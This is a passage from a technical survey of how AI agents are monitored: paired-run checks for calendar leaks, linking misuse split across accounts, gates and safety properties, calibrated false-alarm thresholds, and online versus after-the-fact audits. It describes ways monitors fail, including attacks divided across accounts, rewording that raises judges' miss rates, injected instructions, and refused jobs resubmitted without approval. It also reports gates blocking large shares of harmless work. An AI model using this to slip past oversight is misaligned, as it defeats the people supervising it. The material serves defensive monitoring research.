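Pandey and colleagues study a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free at 10 and 11, and the assistant offers 10 if her 9 o'clock appointment is an ordinary meeting but 11 if it is a confidential interview. A coworker who knows this pattern could guess from an 11 o'clock offer that something unusual is happening at 9.

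The rule is that the offer may depend on the request and on which slots are free, but not on the reasons. Let $q$ be the request and $c$ the full calendar. $D(c)$ is the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, here the free and busy times. Let $o$ be its message, and $\alpha(o)$ the parts of the message that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. For any two runs of the assistant, the rule requires

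$$q_1 = q_2 \ \text{ and } \ D(c_1) = D(c_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha(o_1) = \alpha(o_2).$$

So if two runs start from the same request and the same free times, their offers must match. The two runs above break this rule because their inputs differ only in the private reason, but their offers are 10 and 11.

Most rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", allow or forbid each run on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for rules that apply to the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

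The scheduling rule is a *2-safety* rule, which means that two runs are enough to show any violation and no later run can undo it. The limit on mean response time is different, because enough fast responses can bring the mean back down. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a checker can treat a pair of runs as one longer record and apply an ordinary rule to it, so an existing type of monitor can do the comparison if it has both runs.

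### Why neither run is at fault

The central theorem has a short proof. Under the rule, a monitor with only one run can compare that run only with itself, and a run's offer always matches itself, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, and it misses every violation, no matter how capable the model is.

The theorem applies only if the permitted information leaves the assistant a choice. If the policy said "always offer the earliest free slot", the 11 o'clock offer would be a breach by itself, and a single-run monitor could catch it. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by removing choices that the assistant doesn't need.

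The theorem is also strict about what counts as a false alarm. Because each run complies by itself, an alarm on the 11 o'clock offer counts as false even if the secret really caused the offer. A company would care more about how often the monitor interrupts an assistant that leaks nothing. Xu gives a limit for that case:

$$\frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}.$$

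The left side is the monitor's accuracy when leaking and innocent runs are equally common. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how differently the two kinds of system behave in single runs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose an innocent assistant offers 11 o'clock on 10% of such days and a leaking one on 50%. TV is then 0.4, so no single-run monitor can be more than 70% accurate. A monitor that flags every 11 o'clock offer reaches this limit, flagging half of the leaking runs and a tenth of the innocent ones. If the innocent assistant also offered 11 o'clock half the time, no single-run monitor could do better than chance.

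Language models may fall well short of the limit. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case without error, but nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

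### Where the second run comes from

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a company can detect such leaks in only three ways: by accepting false alarms, by auditing the assistant afterwards with pairs of runs, or by comparing runs while the assistant is working. Judging by the published designs, none of the six agent guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

An auditor can rarely find a suitable pair of runs in the logs, because the user's 9 o'clock appointment had only one reason. The auditor has to run the assistant again on calendars that differ only in the private reasons. An assistant that picks at random between 10 and 11 breaks the rule as written but leaks nothing, so the auditor must test whether the private reason changes how often the assistant offers each slot. If the reason raises the share of 11 o'clock offers from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs nearly 400 runs with each calendar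 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about four times as many runs, and no finite number can give certainty.

Xu tested a comparison that a monitor could make during operation. A service answers one customer while holding another customer's private data. The monitor repeats the request with the other customer's data changed, and a different answer means that the data leaked. The second run has to be real, because when Xu told models to imagine it, their accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing, and the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. A real second run raised accuracy to 65.8%, and adding a rule for comparing the answers raised it to 90.0%.

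Two runs can also give the same answer by chance. With four possible values, this happens in a quarter of leaking cases, but four runs all agree in only one in 64. When the service reworded its replies freely and the monitor compared only the stated value, accuracy rose from 88.4% with two runs to 99.3% with four.

The monitor also needs a rule for which differences count. When it compared only the field the customer had asked about, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that field and raised false alarms on 0.9% of innocent traffic, but it caught only 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. When it counted any difference, it caught 90.4% of leaks in that detail but raised false alarms on 75.7% of innocent traffic. More repetitions don't help it catch leaks in a part of the answer that it doesn't compare.

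*AttriGuard* (2026) applies live comparison to another threat, hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. Before a tool call, the system predicts the call again from a version of the text in which such instructions carry less weight, then checks whether the proposed call still seems justified. A difference between the two calls suggests that the text influenced the agent, but the user may have wanted the agent to follow it. In tests reported by *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 actions that the user had authorised and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. The difference in blocking rates could be chance, but the results provide no evidence that AttriGuard selectively blocked unauthorised actions.

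A company can instead prevent the leak by producing the answer from permitted information alone. For the scheduling assistant, the model that writes the offer would receive a calendar marked only "free" or "busy", so the private reason could not affect its choice. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra execution and loses whatever use the private information had. For example, the assistant could no longer leave a gap after an interview that might run late.

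That seems easy for a calendar, since ordinary software can remove the reasons. It's harder when permitted and forbidden information are mixed in the same text. *AttriGuard* reports a worse balance between security and usefulness when the agent acts on the weakened text than when the system uses that text only for checking.

### Nine judges and an audit

To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Pandey and colleagues showed a pair of leaking runs to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used ten versions of the scenario and repeated each three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them never blocked anything in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 innocent trials, so it probably hadn't detected the leak. All nine models blocked an obvious violation every time,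 so they weren't simply permissive.

When shown both runs together, eight models caught the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. Having both runs makes detection possible, but a model can still miss the difference between them.

The experiment leaves two gaps. Its single-action judges had less information than the theorem allows, because the theorem also covers monitors that see a whole run. Pandey and colleagues also give no results for judges shown two innocent runs. The false-positive rate of the paired check is therefore unknown, and a judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

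Whether real assistants leak in this way is a separate question. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 with calendars that had the same free times but different private reasons. They registered the plan in advance and checked that the assistant usually did share times, so that refusals could not produce a clean result. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the rate. An assistant that leaked in 3.7% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of passing:

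$$(1 - 0.037)^{80} \approx 0.05.$$

At that rate, an assistant that arranged 1,000 meetings would leak in about 37 of them. The result covers only this model and these scenarios, so a company that changed models would have to repeat the audit.

The researchers' first analysis reported a leak. The signal was statistically significant and appeared with different random seeds, but when they read the raw messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to differ between the messages. They had used the wrong $\alpha$ in the formal rule, and they withdrew the finding because the policy did not protect the wording.

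Xu had a similar experience. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in the first version of the benchmark and agreed that no single transcript gave the answer away. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger, higher-ranking or later one, so a monitor could do well without comparing runs. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. An auditor who compares runs has to check that they differ only in the secret, and a model's confirmation isn't enough.

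### Linking conversations across accounts

Misuse across accounts resembles another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, in which a system splits a secret into several shares and must never release all of them. Each run may release one share, so the breach shows only across runs. A monitor for an AI service must combine the runs without knowing which of many thousands of conversations contain the shares.

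Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this task. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. An ordinary single-conversation monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning.
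3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request itself is suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

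Several moderate scores can trigger a review even if none would do so alone. The system compares each request with cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation, which reduces computation. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, because the system rarely called the model that reads across conversations.

Brown and colleagues split each harmful project across multiple accounts and mixed the requests into simulated traffic. They counted a project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini.

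| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmful projects caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking conversations helped, but the single-conversation monitor still caught more than half of the projects, so many conversations must have contained some evidence on their own. These attacks were harder to see than most, but they were not invisible in the sense of the scheduling theorem. At a ratio of 100 to 1, catching 85% of projects required refusing 4.30% of innocent conversations with linking and 9.01% without it. Linking also caught the projects about 30% earlier.

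The false alarms are a serious problem. The larger stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 innocent ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 innocent conversations. A real service probably has a much higher share of innocent traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking shrinks as that share grows. The harmful conversations also came from security exercises, while the innocent ones came mostly from coding and web tasks, which may have made the two kinds easier to separate than they would be in practice.

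Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related conversations could end up in different clusters, which delayed review. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms. A lasting suspicion score creates the same problem within a loop. Brown and colleagues responded by letting a request belong to several clusters and removing duplicates from the stored evidence.

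In the exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

### Who may read the linked conversations?

To link conversations, a provider or its customer has to keep them for a while. Many businesses have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the provider deletes each request after processing it. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days if they used its most capable models. The reason given in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged ones.

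Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but called it essential, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Some regulated companies could not use the models on these terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that they accepted the need for review but objected to Anthropic doing it. Many have rules about who may see legal or financial material and already employ people cleared to read it.

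Both companies now let some customers keep the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The system was still open only to a small group of companies in late November, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

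Anthropic released a public beta of its own system the same month. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still keep 30 days of data, but in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans it from time to time. The alerts from these scans contain no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

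Separate storage protects each customer's data but probably makes some links harder to find. A scan of one company's storage can connect that company's accounts, but if someone divides misuse between accounts at two companies, some information has to leave both stores before anyone can connect the accounts. An alert that gives only a category and severity may be too vague to show the link. A monitor also can't link a new conversation to one the customer has already deleted.

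Brown and colleagues' monitor groups conversations by content, so it doesn't need to know who the users are. But it passes excerpts from several people's conversations to one model, and it can refuse a person's request partly because of what strangers wrote. Someone refused by mistake would struggle to challenge the decision, because a full explanation would reveal other people's conversations.

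## What can an online monitor prevent, and at what cost in false alarms?

An online monitor with the power to refuse actions can prevent a breach only if there is a last point at which refusing an action would still avert it. Some rules have no such point, and no monitor can enforce them, however much of the run it stores. Others, such as a spending cap, need only a simple counter. Many useful rules also depend on a model's judgement, and then even a small chance of a false alarm at each step can add up, so that the monitor stops a large share of runs that broke no rule.

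### Rules with a point of no return

A *safety property* is a rule for which every violation happens at a specific step and can't be undone by later steps. The office's daily limit is a safety property because once a payment takes the total from 3,700 to 5,400 dollars, the agent has broken the rule whatever it does next. In this technical sense, a safety property doesn't have to involve danger.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must stop the program just before a breach, so it can't enforce a property whose breach never becomes certain at any particular step.

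*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a version of this result for AI agents. Unlike Schneider's monitor, a gate refuses a single action and lets the agent continue. Ray requires that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also let every proposal through unchanged if they all comply. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the record so far complies.

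The first half of the proof shows that a gate can enforce any safety property by tracking the record and refusing exactly those actions that would complete a breach. For the other half, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is an endless sequence of actions that breaks the rule, although every opening stretch of it is also the start of some compliant run. If the agent proposes that sequence one action at a time, the gate has to allow each action, so it lets the whole forbidden sequence through. This is still true if the gate can replace actions with others or decide at random.

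The theorem covers rules that judge one record at a time, which excludes rules about sets of runs.

### A cap and a confirmation

Suppose the company allows at most 3,000 dollars a day to any one recipient. The gate keeps a counter $s_{k,w}$ for each recipient $k$ and day $w$, and it allows a transfer of $v$ dollars only if

$$s_{k,w} + v \le 3000.$$

If the agent has already paid a supplier 2,400 dollars today, the gate refuses a transfer of 700 and allows one of 500. The counter starts at zero each day. The gate must take the date from a clock that the agent can't influence, because otherwise the agent could reset the counter by supplying a false date.

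Suppose the company also wants the agent to send a confirmation at some point after every payment. If the gate refuses a payment, it may block a run in which the agent would have followed the rule. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the agent may never send the confirmation. The breach doesn't become certain at any step, because the agent could always send the confirmation at the next one. Ray uses this rule as an example of one that no gate can enforce.

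A monitor that could hold actions back and release them later could delay the payment until the agent produced the confirmation, and then send both. Theorists call such a monitor an *edit automaton*, and it can enforce strictly more rules than a gate can. But the method assumes that delaying a payment doesn't disrupt the agent's work. An agent that needs the bank's reference number before it can write the confirmation would wait forever.

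An auditor with a finished record can easily check this rule by looking for a confirmation after each payment. The audit comes too late to prevent a missed confirmation, but for this rule that may not matter much, since someone can still send it later.

A company that wants prevention can choose a stricter rule, such as "No new payment until the agent has confirmed the last one." This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by storing whether a confirmation is outstanding. At most one payment then goes unconfirmed. Setting a deadline is less effective. If the agent must confirm within an hour, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the hour ends without a confirmation. But a gate can't prevent the breach, because it can only block actions, not make the agent send the confirmation.

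Checking whether a rule would ever refuse anything can be harder than enforcing it. Ray proves that no program can decide this for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test whether each is at zero. A company could therefore install a rule that never refuses anything and have no general way to find out. A program can always answer the question when the counters only rise and the rule compares each with a fixed number. These restricted rules still cover caps, quotas and requirements such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

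### One formula for the auditor and the monitor

Alamdari and colleagues write rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for the order of events. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later step", so the confirmation rule becomes

$$\Box(\text{payment} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{confirmation}).$$

After each step, a program rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. When the agent makes a payment, the formula becomes "a confirmation must come, and the original rule still applies". When the agent confirms, the formula returns to the original rule. The verdict is "violated" if the formula reduces to "false", "satisfied" if it reduces to "true", and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

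For a rule such as "don't ship the product before the customer has paid", the program reports a violation at the step when the agent ships too early, whether it receives the steps live or from a log. For the confirmation rule, it reports "not violated or satisfied yet" at every step, even when it replays the log. An auditor can get a definite answer only by adding the fact that the record is closed, which the live monitor lacks, and which means that any confirmation still required will never arrive.

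The program handles only the logic, so a language model first labels the events in each step, such as "payment" or "confirmation". If the labels are right, a verdict of "violated" is never wrong. In three text-based environments (truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments), the models' labels were right 77–99% of the time. Small models that labelled events for the program found violations more accurately than large models that judged the log directly.

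That comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers obtained the correct answers by running it with perfect labels. The judges read the rules in English, so any difference between a rule's wording and its formula counted against them. But the judges didn't reliably improve when they were given the correct labels too, so they probably had trouble reasoning about the order of events.

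Alamdari and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to intercept violations before they happen. At each step, it has the agent's model generate several possible continuations and counts how many break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
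- It adds a plain-language reminder of what the rule still requires.
- It gives the step to a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules, not to complete the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. But the best of three methods will look good partly by luck, so a company would have to test which one works for its own agent. A reminder can also prompt the agent to send a confirmation it owes, which a gate can't do, but the agent may ignore the reminder.

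### Why a blocked attempt should not count as a breach

An *attempt* is an action the agent proposes, and an *effect* is an action that has been carried out. An auditor may want to know about both, but a gate that treats them as the same can block permitted work.

Suppose the agent requests a $2,500 payment without the manager's signature. The gate blocks the request, so the agent gets the signature and asks again. A monitor with the rule "the agent never requests an unsigned payment" goes into permanent alarm at the first request. The alarm is correct, because the agent did make that request. But if the gate blocks every request while this monitor is in alarm, it will block the signed payment and all later requests. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* points out that these blocks are not evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

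Resetting a gate's monitor after each refusal can erase facts that later decisions need. If a user revoked the agent's access to email at step 20 and the gate cleared its memory after a refusal at step 30, the agent could send email again at step 31. If the reset erased an approval instead, the gate would refuse a payment that the manager had already signed. Alamdari and colleagues also use a reset, but they use it to keep counting violations after the first one.

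A better gate bases its decisions on effects. The gate that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe already does this, since a refused call leaves the gate's state unchanged and the agent can try again. A separate monitor can still keep the attempts as evidence. LoopHarness, for example, flags a refused job as suspicious if it returns without new approval.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves that a gate of this kind prevents every breach under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate. The gate must handle requests one at a time, so that it checks each against the true list of completed actions. It must reject every action that would break the rule. A rejection or a crash must stop the action. A gate that lets actions through when its monitor times out doesn't meet the last condition.

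A small scripted test used two monitors in an incident-response workflow. One monitor checked that the agent had a recent approval and a recent backup before it repaired a system, and the other checked the destination and contents of its reports. The agent made 34 requests, of which 6 were unsafe. All 6 went through with no monitor, 2 went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. The two monitors together refused none of the 28 safe requests, including those that came after a refusal. The test shows that the design can recover from a blocked attempt, but the requests were written by hand, so its results are weak evidence of error rates in practice.

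Missing evidence can cause false alarms even when the monitor's logic is correct. In a second test, the agent obtained approvals in one system and sent reports through another. A monitor with access only to the reporting system blocked both legitimate reports because it had no record of the approvals. Another version had access to both systems but didn't record which incident each approval was for, so it allowed a report on one incident based on an approval for another.

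### When the gate needs a judge

A counter can't enforce a rule such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". If a language model is used to identify personal data, it will sometimes make mistakes.

Ray shows that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge limits how well the gate can trade off missed violations against false alarms. For any share of violations that the company is willing to miss, the gate must block at least a certain share of harmless actions. Combining several judges that work from the same information can't lower that minimum, but more information may.

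Limiting missed violations can cause many false alarms. Ray had 23 models judge 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that do office tasks. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of violations, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a limit of 5%, every judge blocked everything because the sample was too small. The method needs at least 19 known violations to support a 5% limit, and each calibration used only half of the 35 harmful instructions.

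These judges saw only the instructions, not the rest of the run, so the 78% doesn't predict how a real gate would perform. But a company that has seen only a few violations will have the same problem when it asks for a low miss rate.

Calibration also depends on violations in use resembling those in the sample, and an attacker has an incentive to make them different. When Ray changed the text shown to the judges but not the underlying instruction, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A payment counter isn't vulnerable to this because it doesn't use that text.

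### Small errors over a long run

False alarms add up over a run, as they did for Claude Code's classifier. With an independent 1% chance at each step, the chance of at least one over 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless 300-step run. A company that stops every run at the first alarm will therefore let very few long runs finish.

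The designer could limit false alarms to 5% of innocent runs by dividing the 5% among the steps, which leaves 0.05% per step in a run of 100. This works even if errors at different steps are related. But the designer must know the maximum run length in advance, and a monitor that needs such strong evidence at a single step will miss trouble that builds up gradually. *Sequential testing* avoids both problems by combining evidence from all the steps so far.

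Suppose that agents repeat a failed action in 30% of the steps of bad runs and 20% of the steps of innocent runs, independently at each step. A repeat is then $0.30/0.20 = 1.5$ times as likely in a bad run, and a step without a repeat is $0.70/0.80 = 0.875$ times as likely. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by one of these ratios after each step. In an innocent run, the average ratio is

$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 1,$$

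so on average the product doesn't grow. A running product like this is an *e-process*. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. For any limit $\alpha$ on false alarms, the same reasoning gives

$$\Pr(\text{the product ever reaches } 1/\alpha \text{ in an innocent run}) \le \alpha.$$

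For a limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the ratio is 1.5 at every step, the product is about 17.1 after seven steps and 25.6 after eight, so the alarm comes at step 8. The 5% limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts, even if the monitor checks after every step.

This guarantee makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm when the evidence is weak. Eight repeats in a row would be unusual even in a bad run. If the agent repeats failed actions in only 30% of its steps, the product takes more than 100 steps on average to reach 20.

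The guarantee also requires the right probabilities. Suppose repeats occur in 25% of the steps in innocent runs, not 20%. The average ratio is then about 1.03, and after 100 steps the average product in an innocent run is about 22 instead of 1, so the 5% limit no longer holds. When steps depend on each other, each ratio must also account for earlier steps, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate.

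### Setting the alarm from successful runs

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertain probabilities by choosing the threshold from data. It aims to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer, not runs that break a rule. A separate model, the verifier, scores the run after each step. A simple statistical model, fitted to past runs with known outcomes, then estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one.

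Because these ratios are only estimates, the researchers set the threshold from data instead of relying on $1/\alpha$. They record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then choose a threshold at which few of these runs would have caused an alarm. With high probability, the false-alarm rate on new runs then stays within the limit, provided that the new runs come from the same source. A 5% limit that holds with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

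The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Alarm rule | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on $1/\alpha$ | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

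The uncalibrated score went far over the false-alarm limit, and the threshold based on $1/\alpha$ went slightly over it. Both calibrated rules stayed within it. The estimated ratio caught many more failures than the calibrated score but raised more false alarms, so these figures don't show how the two would compare at the same false-alarm rate. A 40% limit would be far too high for most unattended work.

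*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* questions whether estimating ratios is worth the trouble. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a single fixed threshold. To choose the threshold $\lambda$, the researchers take $n$ safe runs and find the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ that it would have flagged. They use the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

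where $\epsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 4 of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

On maths problems and harmful conversations, this simple monitor was competitive with the method of Sadhuka and colleagues. On maths, it raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solutions it flagged. But this comparison counts only the failures that each monitor caught, and the method of Sadhuka and colleagues caught more. If the extra failures were hard ones that became visible late, they would raise that method's average delay.

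The same experiments confirm that using $1/\alpha$ with estimated ratios is risky. On maths solutions by a small Mistral model, that version exceeded its false-alarm limit when the limit was 5% or 10%. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a specialised verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used the model's own confidence in its words caught about half.

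### An alarm for agents that use a computer

The experiments so far mostly concern answers to questions. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) calibrated an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and failed 71. As in the previous experiments, a failure means an unfinished or wrong result, not a broken rule.

The monitor combines six signals, including how many words the agent produces, how often it writes phrases such as "going in circles", and how unusual the changes on the screen are. It compares each signal with its normal level in successful runs and adds the differences into a step score $S_t$. It then updates a running total:

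$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

Ordinary steps lower the total, but never below zero, so a long run of ordinary steps can't mask suspicious ones that come later. With false alarms limited to 10%, the threshold was 16.97. An agent that scored 2 at every step would add 1.5 to the total each time and set off the alarm at step 12.

The researchers calibrated the threshold on successful runs only, so they needed no examples of failure.

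| Limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

When the successful runs were repeatedly split into separate groups for fitting, calibration and testing, the share of failures caught fell slightly, to 24%, 41% and 56%. The false-alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2.0–6.5% of these splits, close to the 5% the method allows.

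The alarm detects many failures simply because failed runs are long. With a limit of 10%, an alarm that only counted steps caught 34% of failures. With a limit of 5%, an alarm that only counted the agent's output caught 27%, slightly more than the full monitor. The monitor did best on tasks that involved several applications, where it caught 61% of failures. It caught none in the media-player and document tasks, which agents often failed quickly and without any odd behaviour.

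The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only while the agent stays the same. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger model for planning the agent's work, the false-alarm rate tripled. A company that updates its agent every few months would therefore need new successful runs after each update before it could trust the threshold.

### What the agent does after a refusal

The calibration methods above use runs that nobody interrupted. Once a monitor starts blocking actions, each refusal changes what the agent sees, and the agent may respond by giving up, finding a permitted alternative or trying something worse. The error rates measured on uninterrupted runs may therefore no longer apply.

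Ray proves that ungated runs can't show how many harmless proposals a gate must refuse to prevent every violation. Suppose two agents each begin with a proposal that breaks a rule half the time, and the judge can't tell which proposals do. Without a gate, the first proposal goes through and both agents follow it with a harmless one, so their logs look the same. After a refusal, however, the first agent always makes a harmless proposal, while the second breaks the rule half the time. To prevent every violation, the gate must refuse both agents' opening proposals, which means an average of 0.5 harmless refusals per run. It must also refuse the second agent's next proposal, which raises that agent's average to 1.

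Memory can help a gate avoid refusing harmless proposals as well as catch violations. Ray worked out exact results for a two-step model with invented numbers, in which a refused agent makes a second proposal. The second proposal always receives the same score, but its real risk is 60% if the first one looked suspicious and 2% if it didn't. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, a gate that remembered the first score refused 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A gate that used only the current score and the step number refused 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold refused 1.14.

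To see how real agents respond, Ray ran a small open-weight agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 949 AgentDojo tasks containing hostile text meant to misdirect it. The agent did the tasks without a gate and then with each of two gates. One gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge, and the other a 7-billion-parameter judge with a more lenient threshold.

| | No gate | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (of 949) | 45 | 4 | 30 |
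| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. On the 560 tasks where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut the agent's completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge did little harm to the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

Ray then reran the other 389 tasks and compared the results task by task. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the counts were 29 and 22. An estimate from ungated logs would count the attacks that a gate might have stopped, but it could not predict the attacks that succeed only with the gate.

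Ray concludes that the gates created some attacks by sending the agent down a different path. This is plausible but not quite proven, because the agent's behaviour also varied between runs. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 tasks the first time and 38 the second. Some of the attacks that appeared only with a gate may therefore have come from this ordinary variation. A second ungated rerun, compared task by task with the first, would show how many results change without a gate.

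Interventions milder than a refusal can also turn failures into successes and successes into failures. Kumar and colleagues reran tasks with a stronger model that stepped in to correct the agent whenever the alarm went off. Of 70 tasks the agent had failed, it now completed 23. Of 46 successful runs that the alarm had wrongly flagged, 8 failed when rerun with this help available. Some of these changes may again be due to chance. Stopping the agent at each alarm would have been worse, lowering the share of tasks it completed from 80.3% to 72.3%.

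## When online and after-the-fact monitors are tested, which catches more, and how soon?

An online monitor can prevent a violation, while an after-the-fact audit tends to detect more because it can use the whole record. The published tests broadly fit this pattern, but none of those described here varies only the timing of the verdict. The monitor that performs better usually also has better records or more suitable training, so it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from timing.

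The answer also depends on whether researchers measure if the monitor ever flags a violation (*detection*), how soon it does so (*earliness*), or whether the violation still takes place (*prevention*). Suppose an auditor reads the office agent's log every morning and finds every forbidden payment, while a gate blocks half of them and misses the rest. The auditor detects 100% of the violations but prevents none, while the gate detects and prevents 50%.

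### An audit that starts after the count ends

Wu and colleagues compared several defences on their 1,000 harmful loops and on matching harmless loops. In one example of a harmful loop, a refused job comes back without new approval. Every setup in the table except the first includes the single-run defence.

| Arrangement | Harmful loops that ended in a violation | Target jobs completed in innocent loops |
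|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Single-run defence alone | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| With a reviewer of the final response | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| With an audit after the loop | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| With LoopHarness, the online loop-level defence | 0.1% | 96.9% |

The audit could not have improved on 97.6%, even if it had identified every harmful loop, because a violation counts as soon as the agent completes it and the audit begins only after the loop ends. The table therefore measures prevention, not how many violations the auditor found.

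A second set of loops, in which the attacks left evidence inside the runs, doesn't settle this either. The audit halted every harmful loop, but it also halted every innocent one. The literal reading is that the auditor flagged everything and was useless, but the software may instead have recorded any review at the end of a loop as a halt. Wu and colleagues don't explain the figure or specify which records the auditor received.

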